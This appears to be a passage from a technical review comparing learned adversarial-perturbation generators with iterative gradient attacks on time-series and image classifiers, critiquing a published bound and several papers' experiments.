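$$\mathbb E\big[F_x(\delta^*_x)-F_x(G_\theta(x))\big]\;\le\;\frac{L}{2}\eta^2+\frac{g^2}{2\mu}.$$

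The first term is meant to cover approximation error and the second optimisation error. The second term follows directly from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, but the proof of the first is wrong.

Let $d=G_{\theta^*}(x)-\delta^*_x$ be the generator's error on one series. Smoothness bounds the loss from both sides:

$$-\frac L2\|d\|^2\;\le\;F_x(\delta^*_x+d)-F_x(\delta^*_x)-\nabla F_x(\delta^*_x)\cdot d\;\le\;\frac L2\|d\|^2.$$

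The proof uses the right-hand inequality. Because $\delta^*_x$ is the best perturbation, $\nabla F_x(\delta^*_x)\cdot d$ cannot be positive, so the generator's loss exceeds the maximum by at most $L\eta^2/2$. This bound is useless because no perturbation within the budget exceeds the maximum. A bound on the shortfall must limit how far the loss falls below the maximum, which requires the left-hand inequality.

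A linear loss shows that the error matters. Let $F(\delta)=\delta$ for perturbations between −1 and 1. The gradient is always 1, so $L=0$, and the best perturbation is 1. Suppose a generator with one parameter outputs $0.9-\theta^2$. Its best setting is $\theta=0$, where the gradient of $J$ is zero, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds with $\mu=2$. At that setting the output is 0.9, so $\eta$ and the true shortfall are both 0.1, but both terms of the published bound are zero.

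The left-hand inequality gives a correct first term. The product $\nabla F_x(\delta^*_x)\cdot d$ is at least $-\|\nabla F_x(\delta^*_x)\|\,\eta$, so

$$\mathbb E\big[F_x(\delta^*_x)\big]-J(\theta^*)\;\le\;\mathbb E\big\|\nabla F_x(\delta^*_x)\big\|\,\eta+\frac L2\eta^2.$$

For the linear loss, this gives exactly 0.1. The additional term disappears only if the gradient is zero at the best perturbation, which is rare for strong attacks because they push most readings to the limit of the budget. With a gradient of length 5, $L=10$ and $\eta=0.1$, the published term is 0.05 and the corrected one is 0.55. Halving $\eta$ would cut the published term to a quarter, but the corrected one only to about half.

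The published assumption requires suitable parameters to exist for every $\eta$, however small. Taken literally, this makes the approximation error zero and the first term unnecessary, so the theorem gives no information about a generator of a given size. It is informative only if $\eta$ is the error that a particular architecture can reach, and in that case the first term needs the correction.

### What the assumptions exclude

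The assumption of uniform approximation rules out jumps in the best attack, like the one in the example with $|x|$. Baronov and colleagues justify this assumption with universal approximation theorems, which apply only to continuous maps.

This assumption is stronger than necessary. The theorem bounds an average shortfall, so it is enough to bound the average error. If the gradient at the best perturbation has length at most $M$, the first term becomes $M\,\mathbb E\|d\|+\tfrac L2\,\mathbb E\|d\|^2$, and large errors on a few series near a jump add little to the bound.

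Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $J(\theta)$ is at least as high as $J(\theta^*)$ wherever the gradient of $J$ is zero, so training can't stall at a poor local optimum. Baronov and colleagues cite findings that very large networks often satisfy the condition, at least locally. But their tanh output violates it if it has to hold for every $\theta$. For example, with the linear loss and a generator that outputs $\tanh\theta$, the gradient at $\theta=-5$ is only 0.00018, although the shortfall is almost 2. As $\theta$ falls further, the gradient goes to zero but the shortfall does not, so no positive $\mu$ satisfies the condition for every $\theta$.

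The bound also has no term for generalisation error. In the bound, $g$ is the gradient of the average loss over all possible series, but training uses the gradient over only 50 to 613 of them. A generator that has memorised its training series can have a zero gradient on those series and a large one on the full population.

### Fooling rates on nine classifiers

The table gives fooling rates, the percentage of test series whose predicted class changes under attack. iFGSM took ten steps. The last column is the one-pass generator's rate minus iFGSM's, in percentage points.

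| Data set | Classifier | FGSM | iFGSM | Generator, one pass | Generator, several passes | One pass minus iFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 | +7.2 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 | −1.3 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 | −43.1 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 | −10.7 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 | −19.6 |
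| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 | −11.6 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 | −8.4 |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 | +5.8 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 | +0.4 |

Baronov and colleagues describe the attack quality as comparable to strong baselines. The one-pass generator trails iFGSM in six of the nine settings, by 43 points in the worst case. It averages 70.8 per cent, compared with 79.9 for iFGSM and 47.5 for FGSM.

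One of the one-pass generator's three leads is over an iterative attack that had clearly failed. On the PowerCons LSTM, iFGSM fooled the classifier on 11.3 per cent of series, fewer than a single FGSM step did. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) says that such a result suggests the iterative search is stuck. The multi-pass generator reached 67.4 per cent on the same classifier, so adversarial examples were plentiful. The one-pass generator trails the stronger of the two gradient attacks in seven settings.

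The cause could be the LSTM or the attack's settings. Athalye and colleagues list vanishing gradients in very deep computations as one reason iterative attacks fail, and an LSTM that reads 144 values in sequence is such a computation. The step size may also have been too small. Baronov and colleagues allow steps from a tenth of the budget to the full budget. At the smallest step size, a reading that moves the wrong way for three of the ten steps ends at most 40 per cent of the budget from its original value. PGD with larger steps and random restarts would probably have been a stronger benchmark throughout.

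Each entry is the best result from any generator architecture, apparently picked on the test series, which makes the generators look better. A rate near 70 per cent on 150 or 180 series has a standard error of three to four points. If five equally strong generators varied independently by that much, the best of them would look about four points stronger than it is. A bias of that size cannot account for the largest gaps, but it is larger than the 1.3-point gap on PowerCons and the 0.4-point lead on Strawberry. Some rates also can't be simple shares of the test set. For example, no whole number of GunPoint's 150 series gives 98.9 per cent, so the published figures may be averages over batches of unequal size.

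The fooling rate may favour the generator slightly. iFGSM raises the loss for the true label, so a series that the classifier already gets wrong usually keeps the same wrong prediction. A generator that doesn't know the label may change such a prediction to the correct one, which counts as a success.

### Imitating stored iFGSM perturbations

In the second version, Baronov and colleagues run iFGSM once on every training series and store the perturbations. They then train the generator to reproduce them by minimising the squared distance, with an optional penalty on large outputs. This second stage does not use the classifier, so the compute it needs does not depend on the classifier's size. The penalty weakens the attack even if the generator otherwise imitates iFGSM perfectly. For a stored value $t$ and penalty weight $a$, the best output is $t/(1+a)$, so a weight of 0.25 shrinks every perturbation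 by a fifth.

The imitating generator keeps tanh when it attacks because iFGSM does not always change a reading by the full budget. A sign function could only output the full budget, in either direction.

Squared error can average two good perturbations into a poor one. Suppose a classifier switches class when the highest reading exceeds 1, and the budget is 0.4. One training series has peaks of 0.70 and 0.69, and another has the same peaks in the opposite order. The gradient depends only on the highest reading, so iFGSM raises the first peak by 0.4 in one series and the second in the other, and both attacks succeed. A generator that can't tell the two series apart minimises its squared error by raising both peaks by 0.2. The highest reading is then 0.90, and both attacks fail. Direct training would not push the generator towards this compromise, because raising the first peak by 0.4 fools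 the classifier on both series.

iFGSM has no random start, so it produces exactly one perturbation for each series and label. A generator with enough capacity and data could therefore learn to distinguish the two series. With few training examples, it has to interpolate between stored perturbations when it meets a new series, and the result can be a poor average.

Not knowing the label weakens the generator's perturbations in a similar way. Against a nearly linear classifier with two classes, the best perturbations for the two labels are opposites. If one label is 75 per cent likely given the generator's input, the generator minimises its squared error by outputting half of that label's full perturbation, and if both labels are equally likely, by outputting no perturbation.

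The reported results fit this account. On Strawberry, which has the most training series, the best imitators nearly matched iFGSM's fooling rate. On GunPoint, the best imitators achieved most of iFGSM's rate, while weaker architectures fell much further short. Baronov and colleagues attribute the poor results on PowerCons to the small training set or, for the LSTM classifier, to the weakness of iFGSM.

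They also call the fooling rate of the imitated attack a hard upper limit for the imitator, but that holds only for perfect imitation. Their own S4 generators beat iFGSM on two of the Strawberry classifiers. One possible reason is that the method allows a smaller budget in training than in the attack. If the training budget is 0.2 and the attack budget is 0.4, the generator learns to reproduce a stored change of 0.1 by outputting half of its training budget, which becomes 0.2 in the attack. This scaling pushes more readings towards the budget limit than iFGSM did.

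Architecture mattered in both versions. PatchTST was the most reliable generator under direct training, and S4 was the best imitator on the larger data sets. RNNA came next, and the LSTM and convolutional generators were consistently the weakest. PatchTST and S4 can both combine information from distant parts of a series, which may help them coordinate a perturbation. But Baronov and colleagues do not report the generators' sizes, so the ranking could also reflect differences in capacity or ease of training.

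### Training-set size

Under direct training, too, the generator came closest to iFGSM on the largest data set. Its average shortfall was 14.0 points on GunPoint (50 training series), 12.4 on PowerCons (180) and 0.7 on Strawberry (613). Leaving out the LSTM on which iFGSM failed raises the PowerCons figure to 22.2 points, so the shortfall no longer shrinks steadily as the data sets get larger. There are also only three data sets, and they differ in many other ways, so they are weak evidence that size affects the shortfall.

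The amount of training also differed between datasets. Baronov and colleagues used batches of 64 series and trained for up to 200 epochs. All 50 GunPoint series fit into one batch, so the generator received at most 200 updates, compared with 600 on PowerCons and 2,000 on Strawberry. They report that attacks typically stopped improving after 10 to 100 epochs, which on GunPoint means 10 to 100 updates. Training may have stalled that early, so the poor GunPoint results could come from optimisation error as well as generalisation error. We can't separate the two without fooling rates on the training series.

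The same problem affects an older experiment on images. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a generator that turns noise into a perturbation that can be added to any CIFAR-10 image. After training on 50 images, it fooled a ResNet-101 on 17.1 per cent of validation images. With 10,000 images the rate was 80.2 per cent, close to the 85.1 per cent from the full training set. But if each run lasted their usual 500 epochs with batches of 128, the generator had 500 updates with 50 images and about 39,500 with 10,000. With the full training set, the rate was no higher on training images than on validation images, so generalisation error was negligible.

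Other results on image attacks differ on how much data a generator needs. In *NAG* (2017), fooling rates rose with the number of training images. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023), the number made little difference, and 100 ImageNet images were enough for a strong attack on a ResNet-50. The generator in *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024), which aims at chosen classes, did best with 325 images per class. Larger sets made it slightly weaker, possibly because they included blurred or partly hidden objects.

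The clearest case of overfitting comes from *Semantic Router* (2025), which optimised a single perturbation without a generator. When optimised on 10 images, the perturbation had almost perfect success on those images against two models that process both images and text. Under one constraint on the perturbation's shape, it succeeded on only 10 per cent of test images against one of the models. With 50 training images, that rate rose to 95 per cent. The test set had only 20 images, so the successes rose from 2 to 19, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

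Unlike a single shared perturbation, a generator that receives the input can memorise a separate perturbation for each training image, so it may overfit more and need more data than these experiments suggest. The convergence theorem of Haldar and Song ties the generator's size to the amount of data for a related reason, and its guarantee does not cover a generator that grows without more data. If the ratio of dimension to smoothness is 7, going from 50 to 613 training inputs requires about seven times as many parameters and lowers the bound on the shortfall by 43 per cent.

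### Applying the generator repeatedly

The third version applies one generator several times, each time to the output of the previous pass. With $T$ passes, each may change a reading by at most $\varepsilon/T$. Baronov and colleagues mainly used 5 or 15 passes. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last three. They began training with three passes and added one per epoch until they reached the full number.

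Unlike PGD, the generator receives no new gradient between passes, so repeated passes amount to a deeper network whose blocks share their weights.

Several passes beat one pass in four of the nine settings and did worse in the other five. The difference ranged from a gain of 49 points on the PowerCons LSTM to a loss of 44 points on the Strawberry ResCNN.

The losses may occur because each pass receives only the current series, without the original. Suppose an input is a single number, its class depends on its sign, and the budget is 0.4. A generator that pushes every input towards the other class moves 0.1 to −0.3 in one pass and succeeds. With five passes of 0.08, the input goes from 0.1 to 0.02 and then to −0.06. Because the input is now negative, the third pass pushes it back to 0.02. It then alternates between these two values and ends at 0.02 after the fifth pass, so the attack fails.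 In a real series, earlier passes may leave traces that indicate the direction of the attack, but the generator has to learn to recognise them.

When AdvGAN is applied repeatedly, each pass takes the previous output as its new input, so the perturbation keeps growing. *PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds on AdvGAN and avoids this problem by giving the generator both the current image and the original. Training runs through ten passes and updates the generator at each one. The objective rewards a high classification loss and penalises both the size of each step and the total distance from the original. The generator is also trained to fool a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish altered images from real ones. The discriminator changes during training, which can make training unstable, but the classifier under attack stays frozen.

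The table compares the two methods after training against the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3. Success is averaged over seven other classifiers. Zhang and colleagues call the average change the perturbation rate. Judging by their FGSM results, it is roughly the average change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Generator | Budget | Passes | Average change | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
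| AdvGAN | 10 | 1 | 8.41 | 31.0 |
| AdvGAN | 14 | 1 | 9.88 | 58.0 |
| AdvGAN | 18 | 1 | 10.26 | 63.8 |
| PAR-AdvGAN | 16 | 1 | 8.29 | 55.6 |
| PAR-AdvGAN | 16 | 2 | 9.27 | 66.5 |
| PAR-AdvGAN | 16 | 3 | 9.95 | 72.8 |

The new generator's largest advantage, almost 25 points, comes when both generators make a single pass, so repeating the attack can't explain it. Training over ten passes might. The larger budget may also have helped, because it allows bigger changes to some pixels without raising the average change. Two more passes raised success by 17 points but also increased the average change by 20 per cent. AdvGAN gained 33 points from a similar increase without extra passes. Varying the number of passes at a fixed perturbation size would show how much repetition adds.

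Zhang and colleagues do not report success against the classifier used in training, so their results do not measure how far generators fall short of iterative attacks in the white-box setting. They describe a single set of 1,000 images and mention no separate training set, so the generator may have already seen the test images. One of their tables seems to contain a copying error, because for attacks trained on a vision transformer, AdvGAN and an iterative attack have identical success rates on all eight test classifiers at the smallest perturbation.

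The gain in speed is much clearer. Against Inception-v3, the generator produced 335.5 adversarial images per second and PGD produced 5.5. Against the larger Inception-ResNet-v2, PGD slowed to 2.1 images per second, but the generator still produced 332.8 because it does not run the classifier when it attacks.

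## Variational autoencoders: the same shortfall split into parts, and refinement by gradient steps

Refining the generator's output with a few gradient steps would lose some of this speed but could strengthen the attack. Researchers have studied this trade-off closely in variational autoencoders, which also use a network in place of a separate search for each input.

A variational autoencoder learns to produce images like those in its training set. One of its two networks, the decoder, turns a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, into an image. Training the decoder requires knowing which codes could have produced each training image. The exact answer is a distribution $p(z\mid x)$ that usually costs too much to compute. A simpler distribution $q_\lambda$ takes its place, typically a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each number in the code. If $\lambda$ stands for these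 means and variances, the score to maximise for image $x$ is

$$\mathcal L(\lambda;x)=\log p(x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\lambda(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the image, and KL, which is never negative, measures the mismatch between two distributions.

Gradient ascent could find the best $\lambda$ separately for each image. Instead, the second network, the encoder, predicts $\lambda$ in one pass, and training raises the average score of its predictions. An attack generator works the same way, with a perturbation in place of $\lambda$ and the classifier's loss in place of $\mathcal L$.

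### How much the encoder loses

Let $\lambda^*$ be the best choice for an image and $\hat\lambda$ the encoder's prediction. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total loss in two:

$$\log p(x)-\mathcal L(\hat\lambda;x)=\underbrace{\log p(x)-\mathcal L(\lambda^*;x)}_{\text{limits of the distribution}}+\underbrace{\mathcal L(\lambda^*;x)-\mathcal L(\hat\lambda;x)}_{\text{encoder's error}}.$$

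They call the first part the "approximation gap", but it differs from a generator's approximation error, which comes from the network's limits. The second part, the "amortization gap", corresponds to a generator's whole shortfall against a per-input search, such as the difference between EXP-AM and EXP.

To measure the two parts, they trained models on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and on a version of CIFAR-10 with every colour value reduced to 0 or 1. They then optimised $\lambda$ separately for each of 1,000 training images per data set (100 for CIFAR-10) until the score stopped improving. Since $\log p(x)$ has no exact formula, they used the higher of two estimates, both of which tend to be too low. The table gives the results in nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The last column covers models whose encoders had 500 units per hidden layer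 instead of 200.

| Data set | Distribution | Limits of the distribution | Encoder's error | Encoder's error, wider encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | – |

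With the Gaussian, the encoder's error made up 48 per cent of the total on MNIST, 58 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 72 per cent on CIFAR-10. All the images came from the training set, so the encoders' error was due to underfitting rather than poor generalisation.

The true encoder errors may be somewhat larger, because the search for $\lambda^*$ is no more exact than PGD. In one MNIST test, the search over flexible distributions ended 0.12 nats below the search over Gaussians, although the flexible family can reproduce any Gaussian.

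The wider encoder had about 3.2 times as many parameters, judging by the layer sizes, and its error was 17 to 47 per cent smaller. As with attack generators, the cause could be greater capacity or easier training. Cremer and colleagues trained each model from scratch, so the decoder also changed.

In another MNIST experiment, they kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with a linear one. With the Gaussian output, its error was 43.22 nats. A linear map is easy to train, so most of this error is probably due to a lack of capacity. With either of two more flexible distributions, the error fell to about 13 nats, although the encoder was still linear. These distributions pass the code through further small networks, which share their weights across all images and act as extra encoder layers. A more flexible output can therefore help by adding capacity, even if a simple output would have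 been good enough.

More capacity did not always help on new images. On Fashion-MNIST, Cremer and colleagues compared a model with a larger encoder, three layers of 500 units, with one that had a smaller encoder and a flexible distribution. The decoders were about equally good on held-out images, but the larger encoder's predictions scored much lower because it had overfitted. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting the encoder's capacity to prevent overfitting. By contrast, Wang and Yu's wide attack generator was far stronger than their narrow one on test images.

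### Why encoders have an easier task

With a fixed decoder, the best $\lambda$ depends only on the image, so an encoder's input contains everything that defines its problem. An attack generator that receives only the image lacks the true label, so unlike an encoder, it can fall short partly because of missing information.

The encoder also outputs fewer numbers, 100 in the MNIST models compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 perturbation. Amos says that networks with no access to the objective tend to work best when the output has at most hundreds or thousands of dimensions and the solutions are predictable. He also lists smooth objectives with unique solutions as a feature of successful applications. Attacks often have many good solutions, and which one is best can change abruptly. Encoders are not entirely free of this problem, since $p(z\mid x)$ can have two separate peaks and the best Gaussian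 may switch from one to the other.

Small errors also reduce an encoder's score less than an attack generator's. The best means and variances normally lie where the gradient is zero, so the loss of score shrinks with the square of the error, whereas for perturbations at the limit of the budget it shrinks only in proportion to the error.

Perhaps the largest difference from attacks is that a VAE's decoder adapts to make the encoder's task easier. When Cremer and colleagues trained an MNIST decoder with Gaussians, the best Gaussian for each image fell 1.43 nats short of $\log p(x)$. When they trained it with flexible distributions, the best Gaussian fell 24.6 nats short. The first decoder had learned to produce images whose codes a Gaussian describes well. A frozen classifier does not adapt to an attack generator, and a jointly trained classifier learns to resist it. The encoder's large share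 of the error is therefore a warning for attacks, because it shows that amortisation can add substantial error even when the decoder adapts to the encoder.

### Gradient steps after the prediction

Amos calls a network "fully amortized" if it predicts a solution without access to the objective, and "semi-amortized" if it can query the objective, usually over several steps. A generator that receives only the image is therefore fully amortised, and AdvGNN is semi-amortised. According to Amos, one of the simplest and most successful semi-amortised designs uses a network to predict a starting point, then improves it with ordinary gradient steps.

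The network can train on the score of its own prediction or on the score after the gradient steps. The two objectives can favour different predictions, because a weaker initial attack can be a better starting point for the steps. The cubic loss $F(x)=x^2-x^3$ gives an example. The input is again 0.1 and the budget 0.5, so the attacked input must lie between −0.4 and 0.6. One generator moves the input to 0.5, where the loss is 0.125, and another moves it to −0.1, where the loss is 0.011. Gradient-sign steps of 0.1 take the first to 0.6, where it stops with a loss of 0.144. They take the second to −0.4 in three steps, for a loss of 0.224.

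Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, trained encoders on the score after the steps. If one step of size $\alpha$ takes $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_1$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\lambda_0}=(I+\alpha H)\,\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\lambda_1},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score at $\lambda_0$. Near a maximum, a direction with curvature $-h$ multiplies the signal by $1-\alpha h$ at every step, and the steps shrink the encoder's error by the same factor. With $\alpha h=0.5$, ten steps reduce the error to a thousandth. With $\alpha h=0.01$, they leave 90 per cent of it. Training therefore concentrates on directions that the gradient steps are slow to correct.

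This also limits what such training can achieve. In the cubic example, a small change to the first generator's output still leads to 0.6, so the gradient is zero and training cannot move the output towards the better region. Kim and colleagues had a different problem, which was that unless they limited the size of the gradients, the model relied too heavily on the steps and the encoder's initial predictions were poor.

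The table compares four methods on artificial sequences from a known model, on questions from Yahoo and on images of handwritten characters. It gives upper bounds on $-\log p(x)$, in nats, so lower is better.

| Method | Known model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 21.77 | 330.2 | 90.43 |
| 20 steps from a random start | 22.33 | 330.8 | 90.51 |
| Encoder trained on its own prediction, then 20 steps | – | 330.5 | 90.19 |
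| Encoder trained through the steps, then 20 steps | 20.13 | 327.5 | 90.05 |

The test with a known model is the closest to an attack on a frozen classifier, because all the methods were applied to the same fixed problem. The true value was about 19.63, so the encoder alone fell 2.14 nats short. Training through 20 gradient steps reduced the gap to 0.50 nats, an average gain of 0.08 nats per step. The same number of steps from a random start left a gap of 2.70 nats, so starting from the encoder's prediction made a large difference.

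On text and images, each method trained its own decoder, and much of the gain on text came from a better decoder. Kim and colleagues tested this by discarding the encoders and running the search from random starts. With 40 steps, the perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts each word) of the decoder from ordinary training fell only from 62.7 to 62.3. The decoder trained through 20 steps reached 62.0 with its own encoder alone and 60.4 with 20 steps added.

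Going from 10 to 20 steps in both training and testing gained only 0.1 nats on text and 0.15 on images. Taking more steps in testing than in training brought no improvement.

Kim and colleagues also compared refinement with a better encoder. On the character images, replacing a small fully connected encoder with a convolutional one gained 0.13 nats, while refining the small encoder's predictions gained 0.31. With a much weaker decoder, which depended more on the latent code, the small encoder trailed the convolutional one by 1.77 nats without refinement and by 0.42 with it. Gradient steps can thus make up for much of the weakness of an encoder. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a rich enough encoder should, by universal approximation, make the steps unnecessary, but say that even powerful encoders usually fall short in practice.

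### Learned starting points for attacks

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, applied the same idea to adversarial training. Their generator $g_\theta$ receives the image and the signs of the classifier's gradient and outputs a starting perturbation $\eta$. One gradient-sign step then completes the attack:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,g_\theta\big(x,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_xL(f(x),y)\big),\qquad \delta=\Pi\big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_xL(f(x+\eta),y)\big).$$

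The generator has only about 79,000 parameters, judging by the layer sizes. Like the encoders of Kim and colleagues, it trains on the loss after the step. But the sign function has zero slope almost everywhere, so the training signal reaches the generator only through the direct addition of $\eta$. The generator can learn a perturbation that combines well with the step, but it gets no signal about how moving the starting point would change the step's direction.

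The table shows the accuracy under AutoAttack of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against each attack, measured at the best point in training.

| Attack used in training | Gradients per image | Training time (minutes) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, one step | 1 | 51 | 37.07 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 2 | 77 | 44.47 |
| Learned start, one step | 2 | 83 | 48.50 |
| PGD, 4 steps | 4 | 119 | 45.11 |
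| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 265 | 48.68 |

Training with the learned start made the classifier nearly as robust as training with ten-step PGD, in less than a third of the time. These figures measure the classifier's robustness rather than the attack's strength, but Jia and colleagues also plotted how often each attack fooled the classifier during training. Ten-step PGD succeeded most often. The learned start with one step succeeded more often than two-step PGD, even though the classifier it attacked was more robust, so it was probably the stronger of the two.

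However, the short PGD runs were weak baselines. Going from two to four steps added only 0.3 points of robustness per step, while going from four to ten added 0.6 per step. The step size may explain this odd pattern. Each step was half the budget in the two-step runs and a quarter in the four-step runs, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. If one of four steps went the other way, the pixel ended at half the budget. Jia and colleagues did not report two-step PGD with larger steps.

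The random start also did better with a shorter training schedule. In the main experiment, the classifier trained with it lost all its robustness late in training. With the shorter schedule, this did not happen, and the learned start's lead shrank from 11.4 to 3.3 points. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) went back to a random start that shifts every input value up or down by half the budget, because with a suitable step size it gave comparable robustness with less computation in training.

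The learned start depended heavily on the gradient signs. When the generator received only the image, robustness peaked at 36.72 per cent, about the same as with a random start, and fell to zero by the end of training. With the signs but no image, robustness reached 44.26 per cent. Adding a fresh gradient step after the prediction therefore did not make the image-only generator work. Such a generator had also failed in the joint training of Jiang and colleagues.

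Frequent generator updates were less important. Robustness was highest when the generator was updated once for every 20 classifier updates, whereas Wang and Yu updated theirs five times for each classifier update. One likely reason is that the learned start uses two gradients from the current classifier, so outdated generator parameters do less harm.

*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) uses a predicted starting point inside an attack. The defences it attacks first search for the latent code with which a generative model best reproduces an image, then classify the image using that code. To compute a gradient, the attacker has to repeat this search every time the image changes.

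Chen and colleagues trained an encoder to predict the code, then improved the prediction by gradient descent. Against a defence called DefenseGAN, each search took 150 steps, compared with 300 for an earlier attack without an encoder. This saved 11,250 steps over the attack's 75 changes to the image. Against a second defence, the encoder reduced each search from 350 steps to 200. They warn that relying on the prediction alone would give inaccurate gradients and could make the attack fail, but say that using it as a starting point is safe.

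### What refinement reveals about a generator

If a few PGD steps from a weak generator's output reach the loss of a long PGD run, the generator missed only the details of a good attack. If they don't, its output may lie in a poor region, like the start at 0.5 in the cubic example.

The attacker also needs to run the same few steps from the original image or a random start. If these starts work just as well, the generator contributed nothing. The result depends on the step size. With steps of a quarter of the budget, a pixel that the generator has pushed to the wrong limit needs eight steps to reach the opposite limit, so a slow recovery may mean only that many pixels started on the wrong side. Very large steps can erase the generator's prediction and make any start look good.

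Amos suggests checking a network's predictions when the check takes little computation and sending the poor ones to a standard solver. For an attack, one forward pass per image shows which images the classifier still gets right, and only those need refinement. Wang and Yu's wide generator left 608 of 10,000 test images correctly classified. Running ten-step PGD on only those would take 6,080 forward and backward passes instead of 100,000, and should leave no more images correctly classified than the 132 left by PGD on the full set. Against their PGD-trained classifier, the generator left 7,126 images correctly classified, so the same procedure would save less than a third of the PGD computation.

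## Classifiers the generator was not trained on

Attackers often cannot compute the gradients of the classifier they want to fool. They can instead use a second classifier, the surrogate, to make perturbations that may also fool the target. Generators often match or beat iterative methods in these transfer attacks.

The wide generator of Wang and Yu, for example, had nearly matched PGD against the standard CIFAR-10 classifier used to train it. Wang and Yu then tried its perturbations on a second standard classifier, which had the same architecture and training method but a different random seed. Accuracy fell from 90.54 to 14.74 per cent. PGD perturbations made with the second classifier lowered the first's accuracy from 91.59 to 22.88 per cent. The two transfers were in opposite directions, but this should matter little because the classifiers are so similar.

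Wang and Yu also used PGD-trained and jointly trained classifiers as both surrogates and targets. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The target is always a separately trained network.

| Surrogate | Target | Generator, 8 filters | Generator, 64 filters | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 49.1 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Standard | PGD-trained | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
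| Standard | Jointly trained | 4.6 | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| PGD-trained | Standard | 2.2 | 2.9 | 16.5 |
| PGD-trained | PGD-trained | 2.6 | 3.7 | 19.6 |
| PGD-trained | Jointly trained | 1.3 | 2.2 | 17.0 |
| Jointly trained | Standard | 23.6 | 44.2 | 36.3 |
| Jointly trained | PGD-trained | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Jointly trained | Jointly trained | 8.7 | 17.0 | 24.3 |

The wide generator beat PGD in only three of the nine pairings, once by 0.4 points. With the standard surrogate, neither the generator nor PGD had much effect on the PGD-trained target. With the PGD-trained surrogate, PGD caused a drop five to eight times as large as the generator's on every target. The generator had learned only a weak attack on that surrogate, so it had little to transfer.

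### Why these wins do not contradict the white-box shortfall

Besides the white-box attacker, *Adversarial Example Games* describes a black-box attacker, who can only query the target, and a "No Box" attacker, who cannot interact with it at all. PGD raises the target's loss directly in a white-box attack, but in a transfer attack without queries it raises the loss of a surrogate classifier instead. A perturbation with a higher loss on the surrogate may have a lower loss on the target, so a generator can fall short of PGD on the surrogate and still beat it on the target. If PGD had access to the target's gradient, it would be well ahead again, as it was in Wang and Yu's white-box test.

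When generators beat iterative attacks on these classifiers, the usual explanation is that the iterative attacks overfit. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) write in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that generators draw on the whole data distribution, while iterative attacks fit individual images. A generator would then learn patterns that work on many images, while a separate search for each image could exploit quirks of the surrogate classifier.

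A one-pixel example shows how this could work. Suppose that brightening the pixel by one unit raises the target's loss by 1. On the surrogate, the same change has an additional effect of −3 on half of the images and +3 on the other half, so the surrogate's loss changes by −2 or +4. With a budget of one unit, PGD darkens the pixel on the first half and brightens it on the second, which raises the surrogate's loss by 3 on average. On the target, the changes in the two halves cancel, so the average loss stays the same. A generator too small to distinguish the two kinds of image brightens the pixel every time, which raises the average loss by only 1 on the surrogate but also by 1 on the target.

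A larger generator that could distinguish the images would reproduce PGD's perturbations and lose this advantage, so if this explanation is right, extra capacity can hurt transfer. However, sharing a network across images averages out only the quirks that vary from image to image. If the surrogate's quirk were −3 on every image, even the smallest generator would learn to darken the pixel.

### AdvGAN against defended classifiers

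Xiao, Li and colleagues introduced AdvGAN in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018). It trains its generator against a discriminator as well as a frozen classifier. They compared it with FGSM and an optimisation-based attack on adversarially trained classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of 15 cases. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet, for example, it succeeded on 29.47 per cent of images, compared with 22.8 per cent for FGSM and 21.4 per cent for the optimisation-based attack.

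This was a transfer test, although Xiao and colleagues list it under semi-white-box attacks. They assumed the attacker does not know about the defence, so all three methods made their perturbations against the undefended classifier. None used the defended classifier's gradient, so the result does not show how AdvGAN would compare with an iterative attack that did.

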